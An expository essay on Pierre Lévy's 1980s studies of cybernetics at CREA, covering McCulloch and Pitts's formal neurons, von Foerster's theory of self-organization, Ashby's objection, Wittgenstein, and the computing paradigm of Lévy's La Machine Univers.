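# Pierre Lévy's studies of cybernetics at CREA and their place in his later thought

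## The CREA research group and Lévy's five essays

Pierre Lévy, born in Tunisia in 1956, is a French philosopher who writes about computers and culture. He is best known for his idea of collective intelligence, the capacity of human groups to think and create together, which he believes computers can enlarge. Some years before he settled on that term, he worked as a historian of cybernetics at CREA, a research centre of the École Polytechnique in Paris. Cybernetics was the mid-century attempt to explain machines, organisms and minds with one set of concepts. Lévy studied it in the mid-1980s, and the centre's journal, the *Cahiers du CREA*, published his work as five essays. He later came to hold that computing should aim at stronger human groups rather than at an autonomous machine. It is harder to say how much of that view goes back to his years at CREA, and the answer depends partly on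 who worked there and what they wanted from cybernetics.

### A centre for the study of autonomy

CREA's origins go back to 1976, when Jean-Pierre Dupuy was staying at the CIDOC, the institute run by the social critic Ivan Illich. Dupuy had trained in mathematics and moved towards economics and philosophy. He was writing against the large institutions of industrial society, which he thought destroyed the autonomy of the people they served. Illich put him in touch with Heinz von Foerster, a pioneer of cybernetics, who told him to look up two biologists, Henri Atlan and Francisco Varela. *Penser l'autonomie, penser la connaissance* (Lavallée, 1992) recounts this history from Dupuy's writings and the centre's activity reports.

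Atlan and Varela both worked on self-organization, the rise of order in a system without a plan or controller. Atlan's idea of "complexity from noise" was meant to explain how an organism can become more complex through random disturbance. Varela proposed that the order of a living system comes from its own internal coherence, and that nothing outside controls it. Dupuy wanted to know whether ideas like these could be applied rigorously to societies. He thought that a traditional society owes its unity to a god who stands outside it, while a modern society claims to owe its unity to itself alone, and he doubted that anyone had yet made good sense of that claim. The word "autonomy" had also become politically charged in France after the late 1960s, along with "self-management" and similar terms, and Dupuy hoped to separate the concept from ideology.

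A team funded by the CNRS, the French national research agency, spent two years studying where scientific talk of self-organization stopped and ideology began. Their work led to the colloquium "Self-organization: from physics to politics", held at Cerisy-la-Salle from 10 to 17 June 1981. Dupuy and Paul Dumouchel edited the proceedings, *L'Auto-organisation* (1983).

CREA followed in January 1982. Lavallée names Dupuy, Dumouchel and the writer Jean-Marie Domenach as its founders. In *Je n'ai eu qu'un guide dans ma vie intellectuelle : ne pas m'ennuyer*, an interview with the journal *Hermès*, Dupuy (2013) mentions only Domenach and himself, and adds that Jean Ullmo, a physicist turned economist who had taught him at the Polytechnique, encouraged them. He also calls Atlan and Varela's part in the Cerisy colloquium decisive, and says that both were essential to the centre's birth and growth.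 Atlan meanwhile founded a sister laboratory to study networks, and in some years several of its members also belonged to CREA. Between 1982 and 1986 the two groups ran computer simulations of networks of "formal neurons", idealized nerve cells that fire or stay silent according to a threshold rule. Lévy was reading the 1943 paper that introduced the formal neuron while these colleagues were running their simulations.

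Most later references expand CREA as *Centre de recherche en épistémologie appliquée*, the centre for applied epistemology, but Lévy's CV, on the site of his company INTLEKT, has "epistemology and autonomy". The CV is right for his period. Lavallée reports that the A stood for *autonomie* from 1982 to 1986 and changed in 1987, when about ten new researchers arrived, most of them specialists in epistemology and cognitive science. The shift towards these fields had been in preparation since 1984. Lévy therefore knew the centre while its researchers were moving from the theory of autonomous societies towards the study of cognition.

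### First and second cybernetics

The CREA researchers divided the history of cybernetics in two. The first cybernetics dates from two papers of 1943. In one, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow discussed purposive behaviour in terms that fit machines as well as animals. In the other, the neurologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts treated the nervous system as a device that carries out logical operations. Dupuy describes their common ambition, which John von Neumann and Claude Shannon shared, as a science of the mind built from notions that the sciences of matter had ignored. These included purpose, information and feedback, in which the result of an action returns to the system and alters what it does next.

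The group's main forum was a series of conferences that the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation held between 1946 and 1953, with printed transactions from the 1949 meeting onward. The topics varied widely. According to the contents list of *Cybernetics*, Les presses du réel's edition of the complete transactions, the 1949 speakers included John Stroud on the psychological moment in perception, Lawrence Kubie on neurosis, Wiener on artificial senses and von Foerster on a quantum mechanical theory of memory. In 1950 McCulloch gave the introductory remarks, and Ralph Gerard then spoke on the problems of treating the central nervous system as digital. McCulloch and von Foerster, whose work Lévy later studied, thus belonged to the same circle. When Müller (2000), in *A Brief History of the BCL*, asked von Foerster where a historian of his laboratory should begin, he said it would have to be the Macy Conference.

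That laboratory was the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) at the University of Illinois, which ran from 1958 to 1976. It was the main home of the second cybernetics, the later current around von Foerster, which studied systems that organize themselves and included the observer in its account of them. Dupuy lists Ross Ashby, Gordon Pask and Humberto Maturana among those who joined von Foerster. In *Article critique : Jean-Pierre Dupuy, Aux origines des sciences cognitives*, a review of the history of cybernetics that Dupuy eventually published as a book, Havelange (1995) uses the example of a neural network to explain the change from the first cybernetics to the second. The first cyberneticians saw a network as turning inputs into outputs to perform a task that someone had set in advance. The second group saw it as autonomous and considered its behaviours worth studying for their own sake.

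The line between the first and second cybernetics is not always clear, and Lavallée and Livet place Ashby on different sides of it. Lavallée, summarizing the CREA research, puts him with the first cyberneticians, since Ashby argued that self-organization was logically impossible because it would need a program that programs itself. Livet, in *The concept of recursivity, from the first cybernetics to connectionism*, puts him in the second, beside von Foerster. Livet also thinks that both schools treated recursivity as a central concept but overlooked what recursive functions can do, such as find the code of a program that computes a function depending on that same code. This seems to bear directly on Ashby's objection.

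Pierre Livet, a philosopher at CREA, and Isabelle Stengers, a philosopher of science, directed the project that Lévy joined. The CNRS funded the project, which lasted more than three years. The researchers traced self-organization through the disciplines in which the notion had appeared between 1943 and 1983: cybernetics, embryology, the thermodynamics of systems far from equilibrium, and the mathematics of dynamical systems and networks of automata.

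Unexpectedly, they traced the notion of self-organization to the embryologist Paul Weiss rather than to cybernetics. From 1948 Weiss opposed the cyberneticians, arguing that outside conditions can influence an embryo's development without controlling it. He considered an organism radically different from a machine because it was a system of several levels in which whole and parts determine one another. Dupuy, in his later interview, credits the second cybernetics with developing the theory of self-organizing systems. The two accounts are compatible if Weiss supplied the notion and von Foerster's circle the theory. But they do mean that Lévy, who worked on the cybernetic side, was studying the part of the history in which self-organization was most disputed.

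### What Lévy brought with him

Lévy came to the project as a historian with a philosopher's doctorate and an early fascination with what people then called "electronic brains". In his intellectual autobiography in *La sphère sémantique*, Lévy (2011) recalls a Sorbonne course on databases for historical research, where students fed punched cards to huge machines in refrigerated rooms and waited weeks for barely legible printouts. He was struck by how much the computer changed the way historians had to work, and concluded that it was an "intellectual technology", a tool whose use transforms thinking. He wrote his master's thesis on communication, teaching and knowledge in a computerized society, an odd subject for a history student in the late 1970s.

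Lévy's supervisor was Michel Serres, a philosopher who taught the history of science. Lévy told Peters in *Interview with Pierre A. Lévy, French philosopher of collective intelligence* (2015) that Serres left him completely free, and that he admired how Serres connected the humanities with the natural sciences through information theory and shared structures. He kept attending Serres's courses for almost fifteen years. With this training, he probably didn't find it strange to read neurologists and engineers as part of the history of ideas.

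Lévy's other teacher was Cornelius Castoriadis, an economist, psychoanalyst and philosopher at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales. Castoriadis's main theme was creation in history, the appearance of new forms that nobody could have deduced from what came before. This is close to the problem of self-organization, but Castoriadis thought there was something in being that traditional rationality could not grasp, whereas Dupuy's group hoped to model it. In his doctoral thesis for Castoriadis, Lévy studied the idea of liberty in antiquity and asked whether freedom is an openness to multiplicity, a unity won through independence, or some balance of the two. He chose the subject partly to ground himself in philosophy, because he did not yet feel ready to tackle the questions about computing that already occupied him.

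He had by then made a first attempt at those questions. "L'informatique et l'Occident" (computing and the West), published in the review *Esprit* in July 1982, came out of his first work with Castoriadis. Looking back in 2011, Lévy identified two large ideas in it. The first was that the automatic manipulation of symbols was the outcome of a philosophical and scientific quest going back at least to Aristotle. The second was that the spread of connected computers marked a turn inward, with the cognitive life of the species as the new frontier after the conquest of nature and the exploration of the planet. He gave this summary nearly thirty years later, knowing where his thought had gone, so it may be tidier than the article. Still, the article predates his work at CREA, and its subject alone shows that he was already treating the computer as part of the history of Western culture. He had also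 read about self-organization in Edgar Morin's work and in *La Nouvelle Alliance*, by Stengers and the physical chemist Ilya Prigogine.

Lévy recalls joining Dupuy, Livet, Varela and Stengers at CREA in a collective inquiry into the origins of the idea of self-organization, in which his job was to study McCulloch and von Foerster. He calls it the start of his plunge into cognitive science, connectionist models and artificial intelligence. He told Peters that through the group he came to know Varela, Atlan and "even Heinz von Foerster", as well as the various trends of American cognitive science, whose leaders often visited France. He remembers the group warmly but in little detail, and neither account describes a discussion or a disagreement within it. The one reservation he records, a doubt that mechanism could reproduce lived experience, leads directly to his first book, *La Machine Univers*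 (1987).

The sources differ on how long he stayed. His CV gives 1984/85. An older biographical note, P2P Foundation's *Pierre Levy*, gives 1983–1986 and describes the research as the history of cybernetics, artificial intelligence and artificial life. Lévy himself says he joined shortly after defending his thesis, which the older note dates to 1983. Probably the CV records a formal position and the longer span covers his whole involvement with a project that ran for several years. According to the CV, he also taught the social and legal aspects of computing at the University of Paris-VI until 1985, and epistemology and cognitive science at Compiègne from 1984 to 1986.

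### The essays and their neighbours

The five essays are in numbers 7 and 8 of the *Cahiers*, and together they fill about 149 pages.

| Essay | Subject | Number | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brève notice sur les vies de Warren McCulloch et Walter Pitts" | Short lives of the two men | 7 | 203–210 |
| "L'œuvre de Warren McCulloch" | McCulloch's scientific work | 7 | 211–255 |
| "Wittgenstein et la cybernétique" | The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and cybernetics | 7 | 257–285 |
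| "Analyse de contenu des travaux du Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL)" | Content analysis of the BCL's research | 8 | 155–191 |
| "Le théâtre des opérations" | Anthropological reflections on the "computing paradigm" | 8 | 194–223 |

Three of the five essays, about ninety pages in total, match the assignment as Lévy remembers it. The other two go beyond it, judging by their titles. One concerns Wittgenstein, who did not work in cybernetics. The subtitle of the last essay refers to the "computing paradigm", Lévy's name for the habit of understanding nature, life and thought as calculation, which is a much wider subject than one laboratory. He used the phrase again as a chapter title in *D'une science à l'autre* (1987), a collection that Stengers edited from an open CREA seminar on concepts that move between sciences. In these two essays, Lévy seems to have been pursuing a question of his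 own.

Lévy wrote a large share of the project. Number 7, *Histoires de cybernétique*, opens with Dupuy's study of the rise of the first cybernetics (pages 7 to 139), which he later developed into his book. It also includes a piece by the American historian Steve Heims on the encounter between the "neo-mechanists" and the human sciences. For number 8, *Généalogies de l'auto-organisation*, Stengers wrote the title essay and interviewed Varela, and Livet wrote on cybernetics, self-organization and the new connectionism. Livet's chronology of founding texts, from the two papers of 1943 to the Boltzmann machine of 1983, is on page 154, immediately before Lévy's analysis of the BCL. Number 9, *Cognition et complexité*, covers contemporary debates, and in its first hundred pages Daniel Andler questions orthodox cognitivism, the doctrine that thinking is computation on symbols. Lévy's five pieces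 are together longer than Dupuy's general narrative, but they are mostly studies of single figures and of one institution.

Lévy dates all five essays to 1986 in his CV and references. Lavallée and Havelange both date numbers 7 and 8 to 1985, and Lavallée gives the month as November and dates number 9 to March 1986. The safer date for numbers 7 and 8 is 1985, though copies may well have reached readers only in early 1986.

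The three issues had a restricted circulation, and by 1992, when Lavallée wrote, they were out of print and hard to obtain. Lévy's five essays did find some readers, including Müller, who cites the analysis of the BCL in a footnote as "a notable exception", which suggests that historians had written little else on the laboratory. The text of the essays is still not openly available, so the usable evidence for their arguments is indirect. It consists of their titles, Lévy's later recollections and books, and the work of the cyberneticians he was studying.

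## McCulloch's logical neurons and the self-organizing systems of the BCL

Lévy's longest essay for the *Cahiers* covers McCulloch's scientific work, which is best known for the 1943 paper with Pitts. McCulloch had been looking for something like it for twenty years. *(Physio)logical Circuits* (Abraham, 2002) traces the paper to his search in the 1920s for a "psychon", the smallest possible mental event, which would be to psychology what the atom was to chemistry. A psychon would either happen or not, and would happen only if its cause had, so each psychon implied something about what came before it. Around 1929 McCulloch realized that the all-or-nothing impulse of a nerve cell might fit this description, but he lacked the logical technique to work the idea out. Pitts, who was seventeen when they met and had studied with the logician Rudolf Carnap, supplied it.

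### The formal neuron

In McCulloch and Pitts (1943), *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, time moves in steps, each as long as the delay at a synapse. A formal neuron has a threshold, some excitatory inputs and perhaps some inhibitory ones. It fires at the next step if the number of active excitatory inputs reaches the threshold and no inhibitory input is active. A single active inhibitory input silences it, however many excitatory inputs are active at the same time. The wiring doesn't change. (The paper wavers over whether the inputs must reach the threshold or exceed it, but this only changes the number one writes down for the threshold.)

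Let A and B be two neurons that both connect to a third. Three settings give three logical operations:

- **A and B:** both inputs are excitatory and the threshold is 2, so the third neuron fires only if both A and B have just fired.
- **A or B:** both inputs are excitatory and the threshold is 1, so either is enough.
- **A and not B:** A is excitatory, B is inhibitory and the threshold is 1.

No single formal neuron can compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of A and B is true. If one of the inputs is inhibitory, that input can never make the neuron fire by itself. If both are excitatory and each can reach the threshold alone, they also reach it together, so the neuron fires when both are true, though it should not. Three neurons can compute it in two steps. First, neuron C computes "A and not B" while neuron D computes "B and not A". Then neuron E computes "C or D".

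| A at time t | B at time t | C at t + 1 | D at t + 1 | E at t + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| fires | silent | fires | silent | fires |
| silent | fires | silent | fires | fires |
| fires | fires | silent | silent | silent |

McCulloch and Pitts also gave a more physiological example. If a cold object touches the skin for a moment, a person feels heat, but if the object stays, the person feels cold. In their formulation, the "cold" neuron fires when the skin's cold receptor has been active for two steps running. The "heat" neuron fires when the heat receptor has just been active, or when the cold receptor was active three steps ago and silent two steps ago. From these conditions they built a net, neuron by neuron, that reproduces the illusion. Their formula also produces a flash of heat after a long cooling ends, which they don't mention. They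 drew the philosophical conclusion that how well perception corresponds to the outside world depends on the structure of the net between the two.

### What McCulloch and Pitts proved

Every net without loops has a logical expression that describes its behaviour. Conversely, for every expression that is false when all its elementary parts are false, there is a net without loops that behaves as it describes. "Neither A nor B" does not meet this condition, because it is true when A and B are both false. A formal neuron with no active inputs stays silent, so producing this expression requires a neuron that fires all the time. A loop can provide one, since activity that enters a loop can go round it indefinitely.

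Loops also give a net a limited memory. A neuron kept firing by a loop shows that something happened in the past, but not when. "Or" also loses information about the past. If a neuron that computes "A or B" fires, its firing alone doesn't show which of the two fired before it. McCulloch and Pitts concluded that someone who knew the whole net and its present state could predict its future but could not recover its past. They told psychiatrists that "for prognosis, history is never necessary".

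McCulloch and Pitts were more careful about real brains. Several of their theorems show that one assumption about nerve cells can replace another without changing what nets can compute, apart from the time it takes. For instance, a net with loops and fixed connections can imitate a net in which learning creates new connections. But they denied that this explained learning, which they took to be a lasting physical change. Their friend the neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin, who helped draw the figures, writes in his memoir *Warren and Walter* that McCulloch knew the calculus was "not even a caricature" of any existing nervous process. It mattered to him that components very like neurons could in principle do the computing.

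Near the end, the paper compares nets with Turing machines, abstract devices that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. Alan Turing had used them in 1936 to define what a mechanical procedure can calculate. McCulloch and Pitts stated, without giving the proof, that a net with a tape, scanners to read it and motor outputs to act on it can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. Without the tape, a net with loops can compute only some of these numbers, because a net of *n* neurons has at most 2ⁿ states and so can't store an unlimited amount of information. For example, no finite net can check whether the brackets match in formulas of arbitrary length. The 1943 paper therefore didn't show that a brain by itself is equivalent to a Turing machine.

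How much McCulloch and Pitts owed to Turing is unclear. Kay's historical study of McCulloch's project, *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind* (2001), presents Turing's machine as McCulloch's model for the brain. Lettvin remembers that neither man knew Turing's paper and thinks Pitts first learned of it in 1944. That can't be quite right, because their 1943 paper mentions Turing machines by name. But its short reference list omits Turing, so the comparison may have been a late addition.

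Livet had this part of the theory in mind when he complained, in a 2004 article, that the cyberneticians neglected the real power of recursion. They mostly thought of circularity as a loop, in which the output of a process returns as its input. A program that obtains its own code can do more than that. It can calculate with the code or, in a simple case, print it. Livet also thinks they overlooked the difficulties that arise with functions no program can enumerate, and he finds a similar neglect in some connectionist theories of the 1980s, which were supposed to go beyond recursion. The 1943 paper provides a small piece of evidence for his view, since it equates Turing's definition of computability with "primitive recursiveness", which covers only some of the computable functions. McCulloch and Pitts may just have used the wrong term, but one would expect such a slip if the details of recursion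 didn't matter much to them.

### Dupuy's case for McCulloch

In his history of cybernetics, Dupuy presents McCulloch as the neglected source of cognitive science. In Havelange's account, Dupuy starts with the logicians of the 1930s, whereas the usual history starts with the computer, which gave psychologists a new metaphor for the mind. Kurt Gödel had shown how to express logic in arithmetic, and Turing had defined mechanical calculation, so a machine that handled numbers could also handle symbols. People could therefore treat the mind as a logical machine before anyone had built an electronic computer. McCulloch and Pitts then treated the brain as such a machine. The computer came after their work, and Dupuy thinks von Neumann needed McCulloch's work to see how the physical machine was related to Turing's abstract one.

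On this account, the cyberneticians mechanized the mind by extending the methods of physics to it, rather than humanizing the machine. McCulloch also anticipated functionalism, the view that a mental process depends on how its parts are organized and not on what they are made of. Dupuy credits him with seeing more clearly than Wiener that such a theory needs no subject, an "I" who does the thinking. Dupuy considers "a mind without a subject" perhaps the most important contribution of cybernetics to philosophy. He also thinks it unjust that neural network researchers, McCulloch's direct heirs, stopped mentioning him after the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's network of the late 1950s.

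Dupuy's chronology is convincing, but he goes too far if he holds, as Havelange reports, that the 1943 paper proved the existence of a neural machine equivalent to Turing's, because the neural network needs a tape to be equivalent. Kay thinks McCulloch and Pitts led the "cognitive turn" that made the mind a respectable scientific subject again, whereas Dupuy denies that cybernetics was such a turn, because it still described organisms by their inputs and outputs, much as the behaviourists had. Vilalta, in *Modelizando a cognição*, accepts most of Dupuy's account but objects that he doesn't systematically treat Shannon's information theory, without which one can't explain how brains and machines came to look like communicating systems.

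Havelange raises a more fundamental objection, to Dupuy's trust in formal models. Dupuy holds that to know something is to make a model of it, and that a model keeps the relations between things while ignoring what the things are. Havelange replies that scientists also rely on intuition and metaphor. She adds that mathematical symbols had meanings before the formalists removed them, and she doubts that a theory of thought can be founded on meaningless symbols. She thinks Dupuy slides from saying that a model represents a process to saying that the model is as real as the process. She compares this to physicists saying that the universe computes and philosophers speaking of a "machine univers", a phrase for which she cites Lévy's book in a footnote. She doesn't discuss the book or his essay on McCulloch, so the footnote isn't evidence of how he judged the formal neuron.

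### Order from noise

Information theory, which Vilalta finds missing in Dupuy, was essential to von Foerster's work. Von Foerster knew McCulloch well, and the two had worked together at the University of Illinois before von Foerster opened the BCL there. His most famous contribution to the study of self-organization is a lecture he gave in Chicago in May 1959, published as *On Self-Organizing Systems and Their Environments* (von Foerster, 1960).

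Von Foerster began with a playful proof that self-organizing systems don't exist. Suppose a system and its surroundings are sealed inside a shell. If the system becomes more orderly, the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to become more disorderly, and the contents of the shell as a whole will generally end up more disorderly. If the shell is drawn tightly around the system, the system as a whole must become more disorderly, even if some region inside it becomes more orderly. One can keep shrinking the shell until nothing remains. Von Foerster kept the term "self-organizing system", but said it has meaning only for a system in constant contact with an environment that supplies it with energy and order.

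To say how much order a system has, he borrowed Shannon's measure of redundancy:

R = 1 − H/Hmax

Here H is the entropy, the average uncertainty about which state the system is in, and Hmax is its greatest possible value. R is 0 for complete disorder and 1 for perfect order. If a system has four equally likely states, H and Hmax are both 2 bits and R = 0. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, then H is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits, and R = 1 − 1.75/2 = 0.125. A system certain to be in one particular state has H = 0 and R = 1.

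For von Foerster, a system organizes itself when R rises over time. This can happen in two ways, and he imagined a demon in charge of each. An "internal demon" lowers H, for instance by forming ties between the parts. An "external demon" raises Hmax by letting in new parts without increasing H. If the four-state system grew to eight states while H stayed at 1.75 bits, Hmax would be 3 bits and R would rise to about 0.42. Pouring sand into a bucket also adds parts, but the grains land at random, so H rises too, and von Foerster did not count the bucket as a self-organizing system.

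Ashby didn't accept the external demon. In a 1961 handout quoted on Principia Cybernetica Web, he pointed out that Hmax changes only when someone redefines the system by changing its number of states. He therefore wanted to speak of organization only when H itself falls. This rule is tidier, but it leaves out growth, which von Foerster had good reason to include if he wanted to describe living things.

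Von Foerster's best-known idea in the lecture is "order from noise". The physicist Erwin Schrödinger had explained life by "order from order", meaning that an organism stays orderly by feeding on the order around it. Von Foerster added that it can also feed on disturbance. He asked his audience to imagine shaking a box of small, light cubes with a magnetic square glued to each face, among tiny glass pebbles that let the cubes move about with some friction. If every cube has north poles facing outwards on all six sides, the cubes repel one another and nothing interesting happens. If half of them have one side with the opposite pole, cubes of the two kinds stick together in pairs. This adds only a little order. By von Foerster's formula, R rises from 0 to about 0.21 if there are on average ten cubes to a unit of space, and to only about 0.09 if there are a thousand. If each cube instead has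 three north faces that meet at one corner and three south faces that meet at the opposite corner, he said, the shaking turns the heap into an elaborate structure fit for an exhibition of surrealist art.

The shaking is random and provides only energy. It moves the cubes from one position to another, and the magnets hold them in the positions that fit. Von Foerster compared this to mutation. He acknowledged that the magnets determine in advance what sort of structure can form. So the example shows how random disturbance can bring out an order that the parts already make possible, not how order can come from nothing. In the discussion afterwards, he added that noise is also valuable because a system that freezes into one state can't adapt if that state turns out to be wrong.

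### Ashby's objection

The cubes don't answer Ashby's main objection, which appears in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (Ashby 1962), a paper for a symposium at von Foerster's university. By a machine's "organization" Ashby meant the rule that takes it from each state to the next. Following this rule changes the machine's state but can't change the rule itself. If a machine really does go from behaving badly to behaving well, something else must have altered it. In a passage quoted in *More on self-organisation varieties*, he concludes that "no machine can be self-organizing in this sense", and that it can only seem so when it is coupled to a second machine. The two together then follow one fixed rule. His homeostat, a device that regained stability after a disturbance, worked this way, with a higher level making random changes to the lower one.

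Von Foerster and Ashby agreed that nothing organizes itself in isolation, but they differed over what counts as organization. In the box of cubes, the arrangement changes while the rule, meaning the magnets and the shaking, stays the same. The cubes have therefore become organized by von Foerster's measure, but their organization hasn't changed by Ashby's definition.

Livet's point about recursion, that a program can obtain its own code and write an improved version, seems to refute Ashby. Ashby could fairly reply that the computer running the program still follows the same rule throughout, and that the program is just part of the computer's state. But then whether the system organizes itself depends on whether one is describing the program or the computer. Gershenson and Heylighen generalize the point in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, where they argue that the same system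 can appear to organize or disorganize itself depending on how finely an observer describes it. Von Foerster had already noticed how hard it is to say where a self-organizing system begins and ends. By 1984, in his lecture *Disorder/Order*, he leaned towards the view that people invent order and disorder rather than discover them, and the second cybernetics included the observer in this sense.

### Networks with and without a task

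The two schools could study the same formal neurons. The exclusive-or net is built for a set task. Someone first writes down the table of inputs and outputs, and the net either reproduces it or fails. Another net might consist of two neurons with a threshold of 1 that excite each other and receive no inputs from outside. If both are silent, they stay silent, and if both fire, they keep firing. If only one fires, they alternate forever. This net has no set task, but it has three distinct behaviours of its own, and one can study which starting states lead to each. According to Havelange, Dupuy regards this change of viewpoint as the real fulfilment of the cybernetic project.

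In practice the BCL didn't give up tasks. In a long 1967 paper, von Foerster studied networks that compute the constant features in a changing pattern of stimuli. He noted that ten neurons can be connected in about 10³⁰ ways and that many different networks can produce the same response, so nobody can infer a network's wiring from its behaviour alone.

Dupuy hoped that behaviours like the two-neuron loop's, in which a system settles into a state it has produced itself, might explain thought better than symbol manipulation does. Havelange asks what is cognitive about them. A pair of neurons that keeps firing is stable, but a stone is stable too. She answers that a stable state has cognitive significance only as part of an organism that continually produces its own material substance, which is how Varela and Maturana defined a living thing, and that the mathematics alone can't provide this.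 She seems to be right about this, because R measures how orderly a set of states is and has the same value whether the states belong to a brain or to a box of magnets.

In his 1994 book, Dupuy judged that cybernetics had failed, having missed its chance to join up with biology, psychology, phenomenology, the physics of disordered systems and the social sciences. Havelange found this too gloomy, or gloomy for the wrong reason, since formal models and theories without a subject had by then spread through most of these fields. Nearly twenty years later Dupuy used a milder term, "productive failure", for a project that doesn't achieve the control it aimed at but leaves room for unexpected encounters. The first cyberneticians, he said, had treated other disciplines as territory to conquer. Researchers in the second cybernetics repeated the mistake with their own general theory of order from noise,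 and economists could fairly answer that they had studied spontaneous order long before. Research on self-organization now flourishes in several sciences that have little to do with one another. Dupuy counted CREA as a productive failure too. He had tried and failed to get its psychologists of reasoning to work with its economists of rationality, and he thought the centre's best work had come out of the disorder.

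## Calculation and language in La Machine Univers

If the brain is a logical machine, as McCulloch thought, then thinking is a kind of calculation. Lévy's "computing paradigm" (*paradigme du calcul*) extends the same idea to life and nature. From 1985 to 1987 he tried to work out where this paradigm came from and how far to believe it. His CREA essays "Wittgenstein et la cybernétique" and "Le théâtre des opérations" belong to this work, which culminated in *La Machine Univers*.

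### Why a historian of cybernetics would read Wittgenstein

Wittgenstein is connected with cybernetics mainly through his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). In it he held that every complex proposition is a truth function of elementary ones, which means that its truth or falsity depends only on theirs. "Exclusive or" is one such function, and the three-neuron net for it computes what Wittgenstein would have set out in a truth table. Pitts also had an indirect personal link to Wittgenstein, having studied with Carnap, who had discussed the *Tractatus* at length with the philosophers of the Vienna Circle.

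The match isn't perfect. Wittgenstein built all truth functions by repeating a single operation, which denies several propositions together. For two propositions this is "neither A nor B", which formal neurons can produce only if one of them fires all the time. The *Tractatus* also has no counterpart to the neurons' time steps.

Wittgenstein later gave up much of this picture. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he held that the meaning of a word is in most cases its use in the language, which people learn along with activities such as giving orders or buying apples. He also thought that following a rule depends on shared practice. Someone who has seen 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue the series in many ways, each of which fits some rule, and 10 is correct only because people share a practice in which they train and correct one another. On this view, calculation is something people do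 within a language and a way of life, so a net that reproduces a truth table doesn't yet mean anything by it.

In *Le numérique à partir du deuxième Wittgenstein*, Guébo and Odi (2023) also see a line of descent between computing and the philosophy of language. According to Havelange, Dupuy thought that cybernetics had always depended on a philosophy of language rather than a philosophy of mind.

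The comparison between truth tables and neural nets is standard, and Lévy very probably made it in an essay with this title. He may also have used Wittgenstein's later work to criticize his earlier work, but this is a guess, suggested by the central claim of *La Machine Univers* that computers have reversed the order in which the later Wittgenstein placed language and calculation.

### The computing paradigm

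Lévy wrote about calculation repeatedly under slightly different titles. His CV on the INTLEKT site lists "Être et calcul" (being and calculation) in 1985 and "L'univers du calcul" in 1986. "Le paradigme du calcul", his 31-page chapter in Stengers's collection, followed in 1987, the same year as La Machine Univers. The book ends with an "anthropological mutation" in which operations replace meaning. "Le théâtre des opérations" may well have been a first version of that ending, given its anthropological subtitle.

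In the book, Lévy asks what scientists are doing when they describe something as calculation or information processing. They may be drawing an analogy, building a model to predict its behavior without claiming anything about its nature, or saying that it really is a machine. He accepts the analogies and models but rejects the identification, because admitting that a calculation can represent a process is different from claiming that the process is a calculation. He also distinguishes the computational paradigm from the use of computers. A firm can use a computer for its payroll without believing that thought is computation.

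Lévy thinks the paradigm nevertheless changes standards. In the human sciences, some people now count a theory as rigorous only if they can program it, and they dismiss the rest as rhetoric. Administrators, armies and businesses like the paradigm because it gives them criteria for decisions.

The French association of computer scientists gave *La Machine Univers* its book award, but academics from the universities of Paris 12 and Paris 13 were more critical. After a seminar on the book at the end of the 1980s, they wrote criticisms of it and questioned Lévy at a round table. *Culture et paradigme informatique* (Mœglin, 2018) collects their criticisms and the round table. The 2018 date is that of the online edition, and the discussions are much older.

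### From Babylon to the computer

Lévy told Peters he had wanted to show that computing "does not come from another planet" but has deep roots in Western science, philosophy and art. His history starts in the ancient Near East, where scribes had no proofs and trusted their recipes for calculating because they had inherited them. The Greeks introduced proof, which Lévy connects with democracy, because citizens who no longer accepted a law on the authority of a king or priest had to persuade one another, and a theorem was the one certainty a free man could accept. Mathematics then became the model for understanding nature, and Aristotle's study of argument led to formal logic.

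According to Lévy, proof began to turn back into calculation in the nineteenth century. Logicians built formal systems, where one derives theorems by moving symbols according to rules, without asking what the symbols mean. Their work produced the theory of what such systems can't do and the abstract automaton on which the computer is based. Cybernetics added the idea that the nervous system has the same form as a logical machine. That idea led easily to the belief that the world itself rests on computation. Lévy suggests that mathematicians with computers have returned to the spirit of the old Near Eastern civilizations, relying on procedures that work rather than on reasons.

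Roger Bautier admires this history but rejects its final step. A computer can decide whether any given number is prime, because a procedure exists that always ends in a yes or a no. For other questions, there is only a procedure that lists the positive cases. Bautier's first example was the exponents *n* for which xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has a solution in non-zero whole numbers. A computer can list each such *n* as it finds one, but that doesn't rule out an *n* it hasn't listed. This example no longer works, because Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s showed that 1 and 2 are the only such exponents. In Bautier's other example, which still holds, a computer can list everything that follows from a logical formula, but if a statement hasn't appeared yet, one can't in general tell whether it ever will.

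Bautier concludes that the power of computers hasn't replaced proof. A formal proof is a calculation, but its purpose is to make sure that each step preserves truth, whether a person or a machine carries it out. Lévy had remarked in 1987 that no automatic prover had yet found a significant new theorem. That is no longer true, but Bautier had already said, rightly it seems, that such a theorem would make no difference to the argument.

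At the round table, Lévy kept the phrase "Babylon returns" but narrowed its meaning. He said that computing has nothing to do with establishing truth, and that this was his point. Physicists and biologists had told him that they increasingly relied on simulation rather than mathematics. He called this a tendency and warned against generalizing from it. This narrower claim is about how scientists spend their time, and Bautier's argument doesn't apply to it.

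Bautier also finds the history from Aristotle to the computer too linear. Logicians made progress partly by leaving out most of the ways people reason, such as arguing before an audience or changing the meaning of a term during a discussion. He points out that the cognitivists still hadn't explained how their basic symbols come to refer to anything.

### Three eras

Lévy divides the human past into three eras, each with its own "intellectual technology". In oral societies, people preserve knowledge by repeating it, and time seems to stand still. Writing opens the era of history, in which readers keep reinterpreting old texts and events. The computer brings a "post-historical" era of operational information, which people use at once and don't need to interpret.

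Lévy illustrates the difference between an operation and an act with two strokes of an axe. A woodcutter's stroke is an operation within an order that the woodcutter doesn't question. The stroke that killed Charles I of England was also an act, because it changed the meaning of what came before and after it. If people only carry out operations, there is no more history in Lévy's sense.

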